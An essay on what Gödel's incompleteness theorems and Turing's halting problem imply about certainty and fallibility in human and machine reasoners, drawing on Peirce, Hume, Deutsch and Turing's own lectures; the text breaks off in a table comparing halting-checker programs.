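# Logical limits on certainty: what Gödel's and Turing's theorems show about the fallibility of human and artificial reasoners

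## The question, and what Gödel and Turing proved

In the 1930s logicians proved that mechanical reasoning has limits. In *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica And Related Systems*, the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel (1931) showed that the most comprehensive axiom systems of his day, and a very wide class of similar systems, leave some fairly simple questions about whole numbers unsettled. Five years later, in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, the English mathematician Alan Turing (1936) described an idealised computing machine and proved that no such machine can determine, for every such machine, whether it will go on printing digits for ever.

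Some writers argue that these theorems apply to all reasoners, so no reasoner can be certain, and machines and people are therefore equally fallible.

This inference contains three claims that need separate support: that certainty is impossible, that it is impossible for every mind, and that all minds are equally fallible. Someone could accept the first claim for computers but deny it for mathematicians, or accept it for everybody and still hold that some reasoners go wrong a hundred times as often as others.

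### Certainty, fallibility and error rates

Suppose a pharmacist counts thirty tablets into a bottle, feels sure of the count, and is right. She is still fallible, because she is able to be wrong, even though she is right about this bottle. To be certain, she would need more than a feeling of sureness; she would need grounds that rule out any possibility of a miscount. A reasoner is infallible if it is unable to be wrong, either on all questions or on a stated set of them. The pharmacist might conceivably be infallible for bottles of two tablets and fallible for bottles of two hundred. Her error rate is the share of her answers that are wrong on a stated set of questions. If she miscounts two bottles in a thousand and a colleague miscounts fifty, both are fallible, but the colleague's error rate is twenty-five times hers. Calling two reasoners "equally fallible" can therefore mean that both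 are able to be wrong or, much more strongly, that they are wrong equally often.

The pharmacist's errors probably come from lapses of attention, which the theorems don't address. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing distinguished "errors of functioning", in which a fault makes a machine behave differently from how its designers intended, from "errors of conclusion", in which a machine that is working properly types out a false proposition. Logicians study abstract machines, which by definition have no faults, so better engineering of the parts would not remove any failure that follows from the theorems.

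### Formal systems

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of proof, and a mechanical procedure can check whether any finite list of formulas is a proof in the system. Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for the whole numbers, is an example. It has infinitely many axioms, but a mechanical procedure can still check whether a given sentence is one of them.

A system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation, and sound if it proves only truths. Every sound system is consistent, since a sentence and its negation are never both true, but a consistent system can still prove a falsehood. A system is complete if, for every sentence of its language, it proves the sentence or its negation. In standard logic an inconsistent system proves every sentence and is therefore trivially complete, so only consistent systems are of interest here.

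An incomplete system can neither prove nor refute some sentences, but it may well be right about every sentence it settles. The nearest equivalent in ordinary life is abstaining, by answering "I don't know" instead of yes or no. A claim that incompleteness makes a reasoner wrong therefore needs a further premise, such as that the reasoner must answer every question.

The word "undecidable" has two uses, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* notes. Logicians sometimes apply it to a single sentence that a particular system neither proves nor refutes. From here on, this report uses the other sense, in which a class of yes-or-no questions is undecidable if no single program answers all of them correctly. No single question can be undecidable in this sense, because either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" answers it correctly,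 even if nobody knows which.

### The halting problem

A program halts on an input if its run on that input eventually ends, and loops if it runs forever. Running the program can confirm that it halts but not that it loops, because a program still running after a year might halt later. The halting problem is to find a method that determines, for any program and input, whether the program halts or loops.

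In 1936 Turing asked whether a machine is "circle-free", meaning that it prints infinitely many binary digits, and whether it ever prints a given symbol. He proved that no machine can answer either question for every machine. He did not use the word "halting", and the modern halting proof simplifies his. Both proofs depend on the fact that a program is a piece of text, so it can be given to a program as input. Turing encoded each machine's instructions as a whole number. His first example, a four-state machine that prints 010101 endlessly, has a number of 47 digits.

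The proof runs as follows.

1. Suppose that there is a program H which takes the text of any program P and any input x, always comes to a stop, and always prints the correct verdict: "halts" if P halts on x, "loops" if it does not.
2. With H as a component, write a program D. It takes the text of a program P and runs H on the question whether P halts when its input is P's own text. If H prints "halts", D enters an endless loop. If H prints "loops", D stops.
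3. Now run D on the text of D. The component H has to print a verdict on this very run.
4. If the verdict is "halts", D enters its endless loop, so D does not halt and the verdict is wrong. If the verdict is "loops", D stops, and the verdict is wrong again.
5. H was correct by assumption, and every other step in building D is ordinary programming. So there is no such program as H.

Logicians call this a diagonal argument, a proof that uses a given system to build a question on which that system must fail. Turing worried that the shortest argument of this type might leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong", and published a longer one. He imagined a machine that uses the supposed tester to check all the numbered machines in turn and copies down the nth digit of the nth circle-free machine's output. Eventually it reaches its own number. If the tester classifies it as circle-free,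 it has to copy a digit of its own output that it has not yet computed. The instruction for finding that digit is just to find that digit, so the machine gets stuck and is not circle-free. If the tester classifies it as not circle-free, the machine skips its own number and continues. Since the tester always gives a result, the machine never gets stuck, so it is circle-free and the tester is wrong in this case too.

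The argument also applies to a real program, H*, that predicts halting imperfectly. If D is built from H* in the same way, any verdict H* prints about D's run on itself is wrong. If H* prints nothing, D waits forever and so never halts, and H* has failed to answer. Turing described the result this way in 1950, writing that the machine will answer some questions wrongly or not at all, however long the interrogator waits. He added that another machine may answer the same questions satisfactorily.

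The alternative of no answer matters a good deal. The program that merely runs P and prints "halts" if the run ends is never wrong about anything. It pays for this in coverage, the set of questions to which it gives a definite answer, since it gives none about any program that loops. The proof is also a worst-case result. It establishes that every candidate has at least one failing input, and contains no information about how often such inputs turn up in practice. (Rice's theorem, a later generalisation, extends undecidability from halting to nearly every question about what a program computes.)

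### The first incompleteness theorem

Gödel's theorem came before Turing's, but it is easier to derive from the halting problem. The derivation relies on coding strings of symbols as numbers. Gödel assigned a number to each basic symbol and then a single number to each string. In his scheme, "0" has the number 1 and "f", which means "the successor of", has the number 3, so the string "f0", the numeral for one, has the number 2³ × 3¹ = 24. Proofs are strings of strings, so they get numbers in the same way, and programs and their runs can too. A sentence such as "program P halts on input x" then has a counterpart that is only about whole numbers, addition and multiplication.

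Let F be a formal system that can express all these halting sentences. Suppose that F is sound and that it settles every one of them, by proving either that P halts on x or that it does not. Then anyone could build H. Given P and x, a program would list the proofs of F in order of length until it found a proof of "P halts on x" or of its negation, and would then print the corresponding verdict. Turing described a machine in his 1936 paper that works through the proofs of a logical calculus one by one in this way. The search would always end because F settles every case, and the verdict would always be right because F is sound. Since H is impossible, a sound F must leave some halting sentence unsettled.

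If P halts on x, a system with basic arithmetic can prove it by tracing the finite run step by step. So if F leaves the question open, P must loop on x, and "P never halts on x" is a truth that F does not prove.

This is the first incompleteness theorem for sound systems. The general theorem replaces soundness with consistency, which is a weaker condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any consistent formal system that contains a certain amount of elementary arithmetic is incomplete. Robinson arithmetic, which has only seven axioms about successor, addition and multiplication, is enough. Some weaker theories, such as the arithmetic of addition alone, are complete.

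Gödel's own proof goes through a sentence G for which F proves the equivalence

G ↔ "F has no proof of G".

If F proved G, it would also prove that it has a proof of G, since it can check the proof. By the equivalence, it would then prove not-G as well, and would be inconsistent. So a consistent F does not prove G. The encyclopedia advises caution about the popular description of G as saying that it is unprovable, because the equivalence guarantees only that the two sides have the same truth value, not the same meaning.

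To show that F does not prove not-G either, Gödel needed a stronger assumption than consistency. He assumed that F is "ω-consistent", meaning that it never proves that some number has a property while also proving, for each of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, that the number lacks it. In 1936 the American logician J. Barkley Rosser removed this extra assumption by proving that if F is consistent and contains Robinson arithmetic, there is a sentence R such that F proves neither R nor not-R.

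He compared the positions of proofs, replacing "there is a proof of this sentence" with "there is a proof of this sentence, and no proof of its negation has a smaller number". The program D shows why this works, at least for systems with a little more arithmetic than Robinson's. Let D search the proofs of F in order for either "D halts on D" or "D never halts on D", and do the opposite of whichever it finds first. Suppose F is consistent. If F proves "D never halts on D", then D finds that proof and halts. F can verify this finite run, so it also proves "D halts on D". If F instead proves "D halts on D", then D finds that proof and enters an endless loop. F can verify this too, so it also proves "D never halts on D". Both cases contradict F's consistency, so F proves neither sentence. The argument does not assume that what F proves is true.

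Adding axioms does not remove the incompleteness. Someone who accepts G can make it an axiom, and the enlarged system then proves it in one line. But the enlarged system is still a formal system with enough arithmetic, so if it is consistent, it has a new unsettled sentence, which a machine can write down from the system's description. Since G is provable in the enlarged system, the theorem shows only that it is unprovable in the original system, not that it is unprovable in an absolute sense.

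### The second incompleteness theorem

The second theorem concerns one particular unprovable sentence, usually written Cons(F), which expresses the consistency of F. Because formulas and proofs are coded as numbers, "x is the code of a proof in F of the formula with code y" is an arithmetical relation between x and y. Cons(F) is the sentence that no number has this relation to the code of "0 = 1".

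By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system F that contains elementary arithmetic does not prove Cons(F). The usual proofs require F to contain at least primitive recursive arithmetic, a system between Robinson's and Peano's, which is slightly more than the first theorem requires. *Gödel's theorems* (Detlefsen 1998) summarises the proof. The argument that a consistent F does not prove G is reasoning about numbers that F can reproduce, so F proves "if Cons(F), then G". If F also proved Cons(F), it would prove G, which no consistent F does.

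There is one more condition, on the formula that expresses provability. It has to satisfy certain requirements that the ordinary formula for "there is a proof" meets and Rosser's modified one does not. With Rosser's formula in place of the usual one, F does prove a sentence that looks like a statement of its own consistency. The first theorem has no such sensitivity to wording. (Löb's theorem, from 1955, extends the second theorem from consistency to a system's claims about its own soundness.)

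The second theorem also shows that a system can be consistent but unsound. Suppose F is consistent and contains elementary arithmetic, and we add the axiom not-Cons(F), which says that F is inconsistent. The new system is still consistent, because F could refute the added axiom only by proving Cons(F), which the theorem rules out. But the axiom is false, so a reasoner built on this system would hold a false belief without ever contradicting itself.

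### Which reasoners the theorems cover

Both proofs require only that a reasoner work by a mechanical procedure, whatever it is built from. The Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, is a claim about what such procedures can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* gives Turing's version as the claim that whenever there is an effective method for obtaining the values of a mathematical function, a Turing machine can compute the function. An effective method is one that a person could carry out by following instructions, without ingenuity or insight. The converse is easy to show, because a Turing machine's program is a set of such instructions.

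The thesis is not a theorem, because one of the two notions it equates is informal. Turing admitted that all arguments for it are "fundamentally, appeals to intuition". He argued for it by analysing how a human clerk calculates. The clerk uses finitely many distinguishable symbols, takes in only a limited number of squares of paper at a glance, shifts attention only a limited distance at each step, and passes through finitely many relevant states of mind. A machine can copy each such step, and hence the whole calculation. Gödel, Church and Turing also gave different definitions of computability in the 1930s, and the equivalence of these definitions further supports the thesis. Without such a definition, "any formal system" had no exact meaning, which is why Gödel's 1931 paper dealt with one system and its extensions and could only indicate how generally its result applied.

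Artificial neural networks fall within the thesis. A trained network is a list of numbers with rules for multiplying and adding them, and a program on a digital computer carries out everything it does. Turing argued in 1950 that one digital computer with enough storage can imitate any machine that moves between distinct states, so all digital computers are in a sense equivalent. The limit still applies to a network that learns, as long as the learning also follows a program, because the network and its training procedure together form one larger program with its own D. Adding randomness does not help a machine to be right every time either. If the machine gave the correct answer whatever the random choices were, it would also give it with every choice fixed in advance at the same value, and it would then be an ordinary program.

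The theorems concern machines with as much storage as they need, but real computers have limited memory. A machine with a fixed store has finitely many states (about 2 to the power 165,000 for the Manchester computer of 1950, by Turing's estimate). If it runs for more steps than it has states, it must have repeated a state and will loop for ever, so a larger machine could in principle determine whether it halts. But if no program can solve a problem with unlimited storage, none can solve it with limited storage either.

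For reasoners of this kind, Turing's theorem is more useful than Gödel's. Gödel's theorem applies to consistent systems that derive conclusions from premises by fixed rules, but a neural network that answers questions in ordinary language may contradict itself from one day to the next. Turing's theorem does not require consistency, and it applies directly to any system that answers questions by running a program.

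Applying the theorems to people requires a further assumption. This could be mechanism, the thesis that the human mind works as a computing machine does, or at least the weaker claim that some machine could produce the same answers. Turing's clerk is a person, but one who follows fixed rules and uses no judgement, and the Church–Turing thesis is about what can be done in that way. It leaves open whether that includes everything a mathematician does in finding and accepting a proof. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the thesis warns that recent writers on the philosophy of mind often misunderstand it. Turing himself accepted that the nervous system is not a machine with distinct states, since a small error in the size of an impulse reaching a nerve cell may make a large difference to the outgoing impulse. But he did not accept that the human intellect is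 free of the limits on machines, a claim that he wrote had "only been stated, without any sort of proof".

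## The view that no reasoner can be certain of anything

Fallibilists hold that anyone can be mistaken about anything. They argue for this from what it takes to have a reason for a belief, so they do not need to assume that the human mind works like a machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallibilism* (2005) defines fallibilism as the thesis that no belief can have conclusive rational support, so some doubt about its truth always remains possible. This is weaker than scepticism, the view that people know nothing or have no good reasons for what they believe. According to the encyclopedia, most epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) are fallibilists and tend not to be sceptics.

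The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave the classic statement of this view in the late nineteenth century, in *Fallibilism, Continuity, and Evolution*. He thought people who reason about matters of fact always judge a whole collection by a sample. Someone who draws a thousand white beans from a sack has good grounds for thinking nearly all the beans in it are white, but the rest may be completely unlike the sample. Peirce concluded that nobody can reach absolute certainty, by reasoning or in any other way.

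The philosopher of science Karl Popper based a method on human fallibility. The physicist David Deutsch quotes him in *Why It's Good To Be Wrong* (2013), an essay for the magazine Nautilus. Popper argued that every source of knowledge sometimes leads people into error, so instead of asking which sources are the most reliable, he proposed asking "How can we hope to detect and eliminate error?" His answer was to criticise the content of ideas, wherever they come from.

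Deutsch argues that error would be everywhere even if human senses were as sharp as the Hubble telescope and human minds as logical as a computer, because it arises from the way ideas about reality connect with reality. A perfectly logical mind still needs premises, which logic does not supply. Physicists could reason faultlessly from Newton's theory, which general relativity later replaced, and still be wrong. Deutsch does not find this discouraging. He says in a Nautilus interview, *David Deutsch Explains Why It's Good To Be Wrong* (2015), that the idea of error implies that there is a truth to be wrong about, and that people can sometimes find some of it.

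This view is historically and logically independent of Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Peirce died in 1914, seventeen years before they appeared. The theorems do not apply to the arithmetic of addition alone, yet people make mistakes when they add columns of figures. Peirce's argument about samples would be just as strong if Gödel had proved that all of arithmetic is complete.

### Relying on an infallible source

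Deutsch argues that a fallible person cannot become certain of something by relying on an infallible source. His example is the Catholic doctrine of papal infallibility, which covers only declarations that the pope makes *ex cathedra*, under narrowly defined conditions. Deutsch imagines a believer who hears from a passing stranger that the pope has declared *ex cathedra* that there is no force of gravity. The believer need not accept the report, because the doctrine does not make strangers infallible. It also does not cover reports from archbishops, or the pope's own recollections unless he recollects *ex cathedra*.

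Suppose the believer hears the declaration in person and uses a checklist to confirm that it meets the official conditions. She may have mistaken someone else for the pope, the checklist may contain a misprint, and her Latin may be poor. In Deutsch's story, she has walked in on a rehearsal for which the organisers chose an absurd placeholder text. She works this out by judging the content to be absurd, and she would have judged it the same way without the doctrine.

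Peirce had already made much the same argument about revelation. He said that only reasoning can establish that a statement is inspired, that copyists and printers can corrupt it (one printed Bible left the "not" out of a commandment), and that readers can misunderstand it. *C. S. Peirce and G. M. Searle* (Nubiola, 2008) describes an 1895 letter to a former colleague who had become a priest. Peirce granted in the letter that one could make a strong case for holding the pope "practically infallible", but he could not imagine any evidence for absolute infallibility.

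Deutsch's argument is about the users of a source, and it leaves open whether an infallible source exists. Even if a calculator never erred, a person who pressed the wrong key or misread the display would still get wrong answers. If she did so once in a thousand calculations, her error rate would be about one in a thousand, and a better calculator would not lower it. Deutsch looks for a step between source and user where something can go wrong, so his argument does not apply to beliefs that involve no such step, if there are any.

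### Agrippa's trilemma

An ancient argument, traditionally credited to the sceptic Agrippa, applies to reasons of every kind. Someone who is asked to justify a belief, then to justify that justification, and so on, can keep giving new reasons forever, return to a reason she has already used, or stop at a claim she gives no reason for. For example, a pharmacist who believes that her bottle holds thirty tablets may cite her count, then her record of accurate counting, then the audits behind that record, then the auditors' competence. If she never stops, she never completes the justification. If she cites her own count to support the auditors, she assumes what she set out to show. If she simply trusts the auditors, her whole case rests on an unsupported claim.

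Infallibilists, who hold that some beliefs are certain, usually say that a few beliefs need no further reason because they are evident in themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* (2008) describes the difficulty with this view in terms of probability. Grounds can give a belief a probability of 1 only if they have a probability of 1 too, so some belief would need that probability intrinsically, and it is hard to see how one could have it. Peirce objected more bluntly that accepting beliefs as self-evident blocks inquiry.

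The trilemma is a much better argument against certainty than against knowledge. A fallibilist can end the chain of reasons at the auditors, admit that they may be wrong, and still claim to know how many tablets are in the bottle. Reliabilists go further and say that a belief is justified if it came from a process that mostly produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can show this. Neither position provides grounds that rule out error.

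### Hume's regress and its arithmetic

In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume argued that people cannot be certain even in mathematics. He wrote that its rules are "certain and infallible", but that people can err when they apply them. A careful reasoner must therefore adjust her confidence in each conclusion to reflect her past successes and failures, and so "all knowledge degenerates into probability". As evidence, Hume observed that mathematicians trust a new proof more each time they go over it, and more again when their friends and then the learned world approve.

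Hume then argued that the reasoner's estimate of her own reliability may also be wrong, so she has to lower her confidence further. That adjustment rests on another estimate, which requires its own adjustment, and so on without end. He concluded that nothing of the original belief would remain, "however small the diminution by every new uncertainty".

Suppose the doubt is 1% at every level and the reasoner multiplies. After n levels her confidence is 0.99ⁿ, which is 0.90 for ten levels, 0.37 for a hundred and 0.00004 for a thousand. It does go to zero. But now let the doubt halve at each level, from 1% to 0.5%, 0.25% and so on:

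0.99 × 0.995 × 0.9975 × … ≈ 0.980.

A product of this kind can never fall below 1 minus the sum of the doubts. Here the doubts add up to only 2%, so the belief stays nearly intact even after infinitely many discounts, each greater than zero. Hume's claim about diminutions "however small" is therefore false as it stands. He would need to show that the doubts do not shrink quickly enough to preserve the belief, and he did not try to.

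Multiplying is also the wrong calculation. It counts only the cases in which every level is in order, although an answer may well be right when the assessment of it was wrong. Let A stand for "the answer is right" and B for "my assessment of my reliability is sound". The probability calculus gives

P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not-B) × P(not-B).

Suppose the answer is right with probability 0.99 if the assessment is sound and 0.5 if it is not, and the same two figures hold between each level and the next. Although the doubt this time does not shrink from one level to the next, the probability that the answer is right falls only from 0.99 to 0.985, then to 0.983, and settles near 0.980 as we include more levels.

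Millican (2018), in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, defends Hume on one point, arguing that Hume's zero means indifference. On the modern scale, a probability of 0 means certainty that the statement is false, which would be an odd result of doubting oneself. On Hume's scale, p favourable and n unfavourable cases give evidence with a force of (p − n)/(p + n), so an even balance comes out as 0. Belief in a message would fade to indifference if the message passed through a long line of messengers, each of whom might garble it. Hume may have thought self-examination works the same way, but he gave no argument for the comparison.

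Hume's critic Thomas Reid objected to this view. He argued that if I examine my reliability and the verdict is favourable, my first judgement ought to become stronger. Millican illustrates this with a person who has solved a quadratic equation and will lose $1,000 if the solution is wrong. Her records suggest she gets such equations right 95% of the time, so she should be willing to pay $50 to insure against the loss. If she checks the records again and finds the figure is 97%, she has more reason for confidence in her solution, even though the second check was also fallible.

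Millican's main objection is that reason does not require the regress. The equation-solver can use an estimate of her reliability because she is buying insurance. An estimate of how well she makes such estimates would help only if she had a record of making them. If that record showed that they were usually three points too high, she should lower her estimate from 95% to 92%, but she would still have no reason to change her solution. At the next level up, she will almost certainly have no data, so further reflection would be guesswork.

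Hume did not expect the argument to persuade anyone. He wrote that nature compels people to judge as it compels them to breathe, and that the mind soon tires of such strained reflections. He left the argument out of his *Enquiry* of 1748. The endless discounting would have established scepticism if it had worked, but fallibilism needs only the first step, from the record of human mistakes to less than full confidence. Millican accepts that step for the purposes of his paper.

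### Probability 1 and later evidence

Another argument concerns what certainty does to learning. Bayesians represent beliefs by probabilities and revise them by Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

If a reasoner gives H a probability of 1, no evidence E can lower it through Bayes' rule, P(H | E) = P(E | H)P(H) / P(E). She gives no weight to the alternatives to H, so P(E | H) equals P(E), the two terms cancel, and P(H | E) is again 1. (If P(E) is 0, the rule gives no result.) A reasoner who starts at 0.999999 can still change her mind. If she sees evidence that is a billion times more likely if H is false than if it is true, her odds go from about a million to one in favour of H to about a thousand to one against.

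This is a good reason never to assign probability 1 to a claim that one might later need to withdraw. Peirce recommended something similar in terms of betting. He thought no scientific truth deserves odds of more than about a million million to one. Later in *Fallibilism, Continuity, and Evolution*, he argued that even this small gap matters, because a theory built on absolute certainty may leave people with no place for important facts, which they then throw away.

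But a reason for a policy is not evidence that the claim may be false. If H is true, all the evidence against it is misleading, and a reasoner loses nothing by being unable to change her mind about it. The axioms of probability also give every logical truth a probability of 1, so a Bayesian cannot extend the policy to logic without departing from the standard theory. Not everyone accepts that probability 1 must be permanent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Timothy Williamson identifies a person's evidence with what she knows. On this view, whatever she knows has probability 1 for her, but she may later learn something that makes her lose the knowledge and lowers the probability.

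Deutsch distrusts all probabilities of this sort. He asks, "Can anyone be infallibly right about the probability that they are right?" Nobody can, but an estimate can be useful without being infallible. Millican's equation-solver can sensibly buy insurance based on her fallible estimate of 95%. Comparing two reasoners' error rates requires only estimates like hers, so even if we are fallible about everything, we can have good evidence that one reasoner errs more often than another.

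### Candidates for certainty

The best-known candidate for a certain belief is "I exist". The French philosopher René Descartes argued that even a supremely powerful deceiver could not make him nothing while he thought he was something. Deutsch replies that my knowledge that I think is a memory of having thought a second ago, and memories can be false. He adds that if I think I am Napoleon, the person I believe exists does not exist. Peirce argued that having an experience is not making a claim, so the experience is neither certain nor uncertain while it lasts, and that by the time anyone assesses it, it has become a memory.

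These replies narrow the claim but do not refute it. The man who thinks he is Napoleon is wrong about who he is, but he does exist, and so does someone who has a false memory of thinking. The bare thought "I exist", while one is thinking it, seems to be an exception to universal fallibilism, because there seems to be no intermediate step at which error could enter. But very little follows from it. On the encyclopedia's reading, Descartes himself thought that even a clear perception is certain only while one attends to it, and that one can doubt it afterwards unless one knows that God is not a deceiver.

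The Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein made the broader claim that doubt itself presupposes certainty. Some propositions have to stay fixed, like hinges, for any doubt to turn on them. The encyclopedia replies that being unable to doubt a proposition is a psychological fact, and the proposition could still be false.

It is harder to judge whether people can be wrong about simple arithmetic. Deutsch rightly says that if people were infallible about pure logic, nobody would ever fail a logic test, but this leaves open the possibility that everyone is infallible about the easiest questions. Peirce hesitated on this point. He insisted that fallibilism does not mean that twice two is probably not exactly four. He limited the doctrine to questions of fact, and wrote that it neither affirms nor denies that people can have sure knowledge of their own creations, in which he included the number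 system. Yet he also asked his listeners how they knew that he had not hypnotised them, and advised them not to stake a fortune against one cent on twice two being four. *Fallibilism and necessity* (Haack, 1979) discusses this apparent wavering, while *Charles S. Peirce's Universal Fallibilism* (2000), a doctoral dissertation, reads his fallibilism as including mathematics.

Hume argued that even the simplest sums are uncertain. A merchant can make a mistake in a long account, and if we shorten the account one number at a time until only two are left, there is no particular length at which probability turns into certainty. He inferred that no sum is certain. The inference is weak, because a blurred boundary can have clear cases on both sides, and because a long sum allows errors, such as losing one's place, that a single addition does not. A calculation supports fallibilism better. Someone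 who got single additions wrong once in a million times would make a mistake in about one of every thousand sums of a thousand steps. She would hardly ever catch herself in a mistake about two plus two, so she could not tell from experience whether her error rate there was one in a million or zero.

Some infallibilists think people can be certain of more than these few cases. Peter Klein argues that knowledge requires certainty and that people can have it. One of his conditions is that the believer has warrant for denying every proposition that would weaken her support for the belief. The encyclopedia objects that one such proposition is "my support for this belief may be misleading", which she could deny only if she were already certain. Other definitions of certainty are easier to satisfy. Roderick Chisholm once counted a belief as certain for a person if she holds it reasonably and it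 would be no more reasonable for her to accept anything else. By that standard, people may have many certain beliefs, some of them poorly supported. Fallibilists deny only that people have grounds that exclude all possibility of error.

### Whether fallibilism refutes itself

If every belief may be wrong, fallibilism may be wrong too. Deutsch concedes this, and Peirce called the doctrine "substantially unassailable" but said he did not claim absolute certainty for it. A contradiction would arise only if someone claimed to be certain that nothing is certain. A fallibilist who says "I believe that nobody is certain of anything, and I may be wrong" does not contradict herself. Similarly, an author can believe every sentence in her book and still apologise in the preface for the errors that must remain. But the fallibilist has to allow that someone may be certain of something, so she cannot present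 the impossibility of certainty as beyond doubt.

Hume rejected a related attempt to dismiss the sceptic, which held that if sceptical arguments are strong, reason has some force, and if they are weak, they do no harm. He argued that someone who starts by trusting reason can use it to build a case against reason. As the case weakens her trust in reason, it also weakens itself, until nothing is left of either.

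### Being fallible about necessary truths

It seems odd to call anyone fallible about a statement that could not have been false. Philosophers often define fallible knowledge as knowledge based on grounds that do not guarantee that the belief is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this definition fails for mathematics. A necessarily true statement is true whatever the grounds, so even a lucky guess would "guarantee" it.

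A person can be fallible about a necessary truth if the method they used to reach it could have misled them. Suppose a student thinks that every odd number above 10 that is not divisible by 3 or 5 is prime, and concludes that 97 is prime. That conclusion is necessarily true, but the student is fallible about it because the same rule implies that 91, which is 7 × 13, is prime. Gava also separates necessity from infallibility in *Can Transcendental Philosophy Endorse Fallibilism?*, arguing that one can in principle doubt a necessary truth, even if one can know it without relying on experience, but cannot doubt a proposition that one knows infallibly.

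This repair depends on what counts as the method. A person who answers "four" to every question is never wrong about two plus two, but only because his method is described so narrowly that it covers only one answer. To be certain, he would need grounds for thinking that "four" is the right answer here, and the way he arrived at those grounds might also lead to mistakes.

### Whether the limit is logical or biological

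The case against certainty mixes facts about reasons with facts about people. It conflates four sources of error that a change of hardware would affect differently.

The regress of justification applies to any reasoner, whatever it is made of. A silicon reasoner asked for its grounds, and then for the grounds for those, has only the same three options as the pharmacist. Peirce's sampling argument also applies to any reasoner, because drawing a thousand white beans entails nothing about the color of the next one, and any principle used to infer that color needs grounds of its own. The regress shows that a reasoner's grounds, when traced back, do not exclude error, but it does not show how often the reasoner is wrong.

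Gödel's and Turing's limits apply on any hardware, as long as the reasoner follows a mechanical procedure. But they are no reason to doubt an answer that the reasoner has proved from true premises.

Noise affects every physical device, but some far more than others. A microprocessor can carry out billions of operations a second for years without a fault, which no human clerk can come close to matching. Running the same computation on several machines and taking a majority vote reduces errors further. If three machines each fail independently once in a thousand times, a majority of them will fail together only about three times in a million. Adding more machines lowers this rate, but it never reaches zero as long as each machine has some chance of failing. A majority vote also doesn't protect against a fault that all the machines share. These limits are physical, so they don't apply to Turing's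 abstract machines.

Of the sources of error listed, only evolved habits of thought are biological. People's attention lapses, they fill gaps in their memories, and they overlook things in plain view, as Deutsch notes, citing the psychologists Christopher Chabris and Daniel Simons. A reasoner with a different history need not have these weaknesses, although one that learned from human writing might pick up some of them.

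If certainty is impossible for every mind, the reason is logical, and the main argument for this is the regress. Biology and engineering affect how often a reasoner makes mistakes. Deutsch's imagined person with perfect senses and a perfectly logical mind might never miscalculate, but she would still have to start from premises she could not prove.

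## The view that an intelligent machine must risk error

Fallibilists hold that every reasoner can make mistakes. Turing thought a designer might deliberately accept this possibility, because a machine that is sometimes wrong may do things that an infallible one cannot. He argued this in his *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, a talk to the London Mathematical Society about the Automatic Computing Engine, a computer he had designed for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. The philosopher Jack Copeland included the text in *The Essential Turing* (2004), an annotated collection of Turing's writings.

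### Fair play for machines

Turing was answering an objection to the idea of an intelligent machine. For certain logical systems, no machine can correctly sort every formula into provable and unprovable, so a machine built to do this must sometimes fail to answer. According to the objection, a mathematician faced with such a formula would look for new methods of proof and ought eventually to reach a decision.

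Turing replied that this comparison is unfair. An engineer could arrange for the machine to give an occasional wrong answer instead of no answer. Mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques, but people overlook these blunders and give them another chance. Turing asked for the same "fair play" for the machine and concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He added that several theorems prove almost exactly this, but that they do not determine how much intelligence a machine may display if it "makes no pretence at infallibility". He also thought fair play included training, because mathematicians learn from other people for years and add little to existing knowledge, so a machine should have contact with people as well, perhaps by playing chess against them.

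The word "almost" matters because Turing's theorem allows a machine that is never wrong but sometimes gives no answer. The claim about intelligence follows from the theorem only if one also assumes that an intelligent machine must answer.

Turing had a practical reason for adding this. In his 1945 design report for the Engine, he wrote that a machine might display intelligence "at the risk of its making occasional serious mistakes", and that it could then probably play very good chess. Copeland connects this with heuristic search, which uses rules of thumb to shorten a search but sometimes misses the right answer. Turing knew the method from the bombe, the codebreaking machine he designed during the war.

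Turing went further in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio programme in about 1951. He described a machine that can tell whether a formula of a logical system is provable or disprovable, but that runs for ever if the formula is neither. He compared this to mathematicians working for centuries on Fermat's last theorem without settling it. Such a machine makes no mistakes unless it breaks down, he said, while a mathematician makes some. Turing called the danger of these mistakes "an unavoidable corollary" of the mathematician's power to hit on an entirely new method. As evidence, he said that the most reliable people don't usually find really new methods.

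The idea that inventive reasoners must tolerate mistakes comes from observing people, and no theorem supports it. It also fails to distinguish mistakes made while searching from mistakes in the final answer. A mathematician can try many bad ideas and publish only the proof she has checked. Similarly, a program can generate candidate proofs at random and print only those that a proof checker accepts. If the axioms are true and the checker works, everything the program prints is true, however bad its guesses were, but it prints nothing when no candidate passes. Inventive reasoners therefore need to tolerate mistakes in their searches, but in their answers only if they must answer before they finish checking or have no way to check.

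Turing also recognised that permission to err is of little use by itself. A machine that made every possible statement would eventually make all the true ones, but its verdicts would be worthless because it would produce truths and falsehoods about equally often. He expected a good machine to produce truths more often than that, though he doubted that anyone could state this expectation exactly. He also wanted the machine to learn, since one that repeated the same mistake over and over would give itself away. His 1950 paper observes that a learned process cannot give results that are a hundred per cent certain, because then nobody could unlearn it, and Bayesians avoid assigning probability 1 for the same reason.

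Copeland suggests that Turing saw learning as the real answer to the objection. When a tutor shows the machine a better method, it becomes a different Turing machine that can prove more. This works as long as the help comes from outside, because Turing's theorem still applies to a machine that improves itself by a fixed program.

### Answers that the machine may take back

Four possible programs for the halting problem each take a program P and an input x, run P on x, and print "halts" if the run ends. They differ only in what they do while P is still running.

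| While P is still running | Wrong answers | Missing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Print "loops" after a million steps, then stop | For every P that halts later | None |
| Print "I don't know" after a million steps, then stop | None | For every P that loops or halts later |
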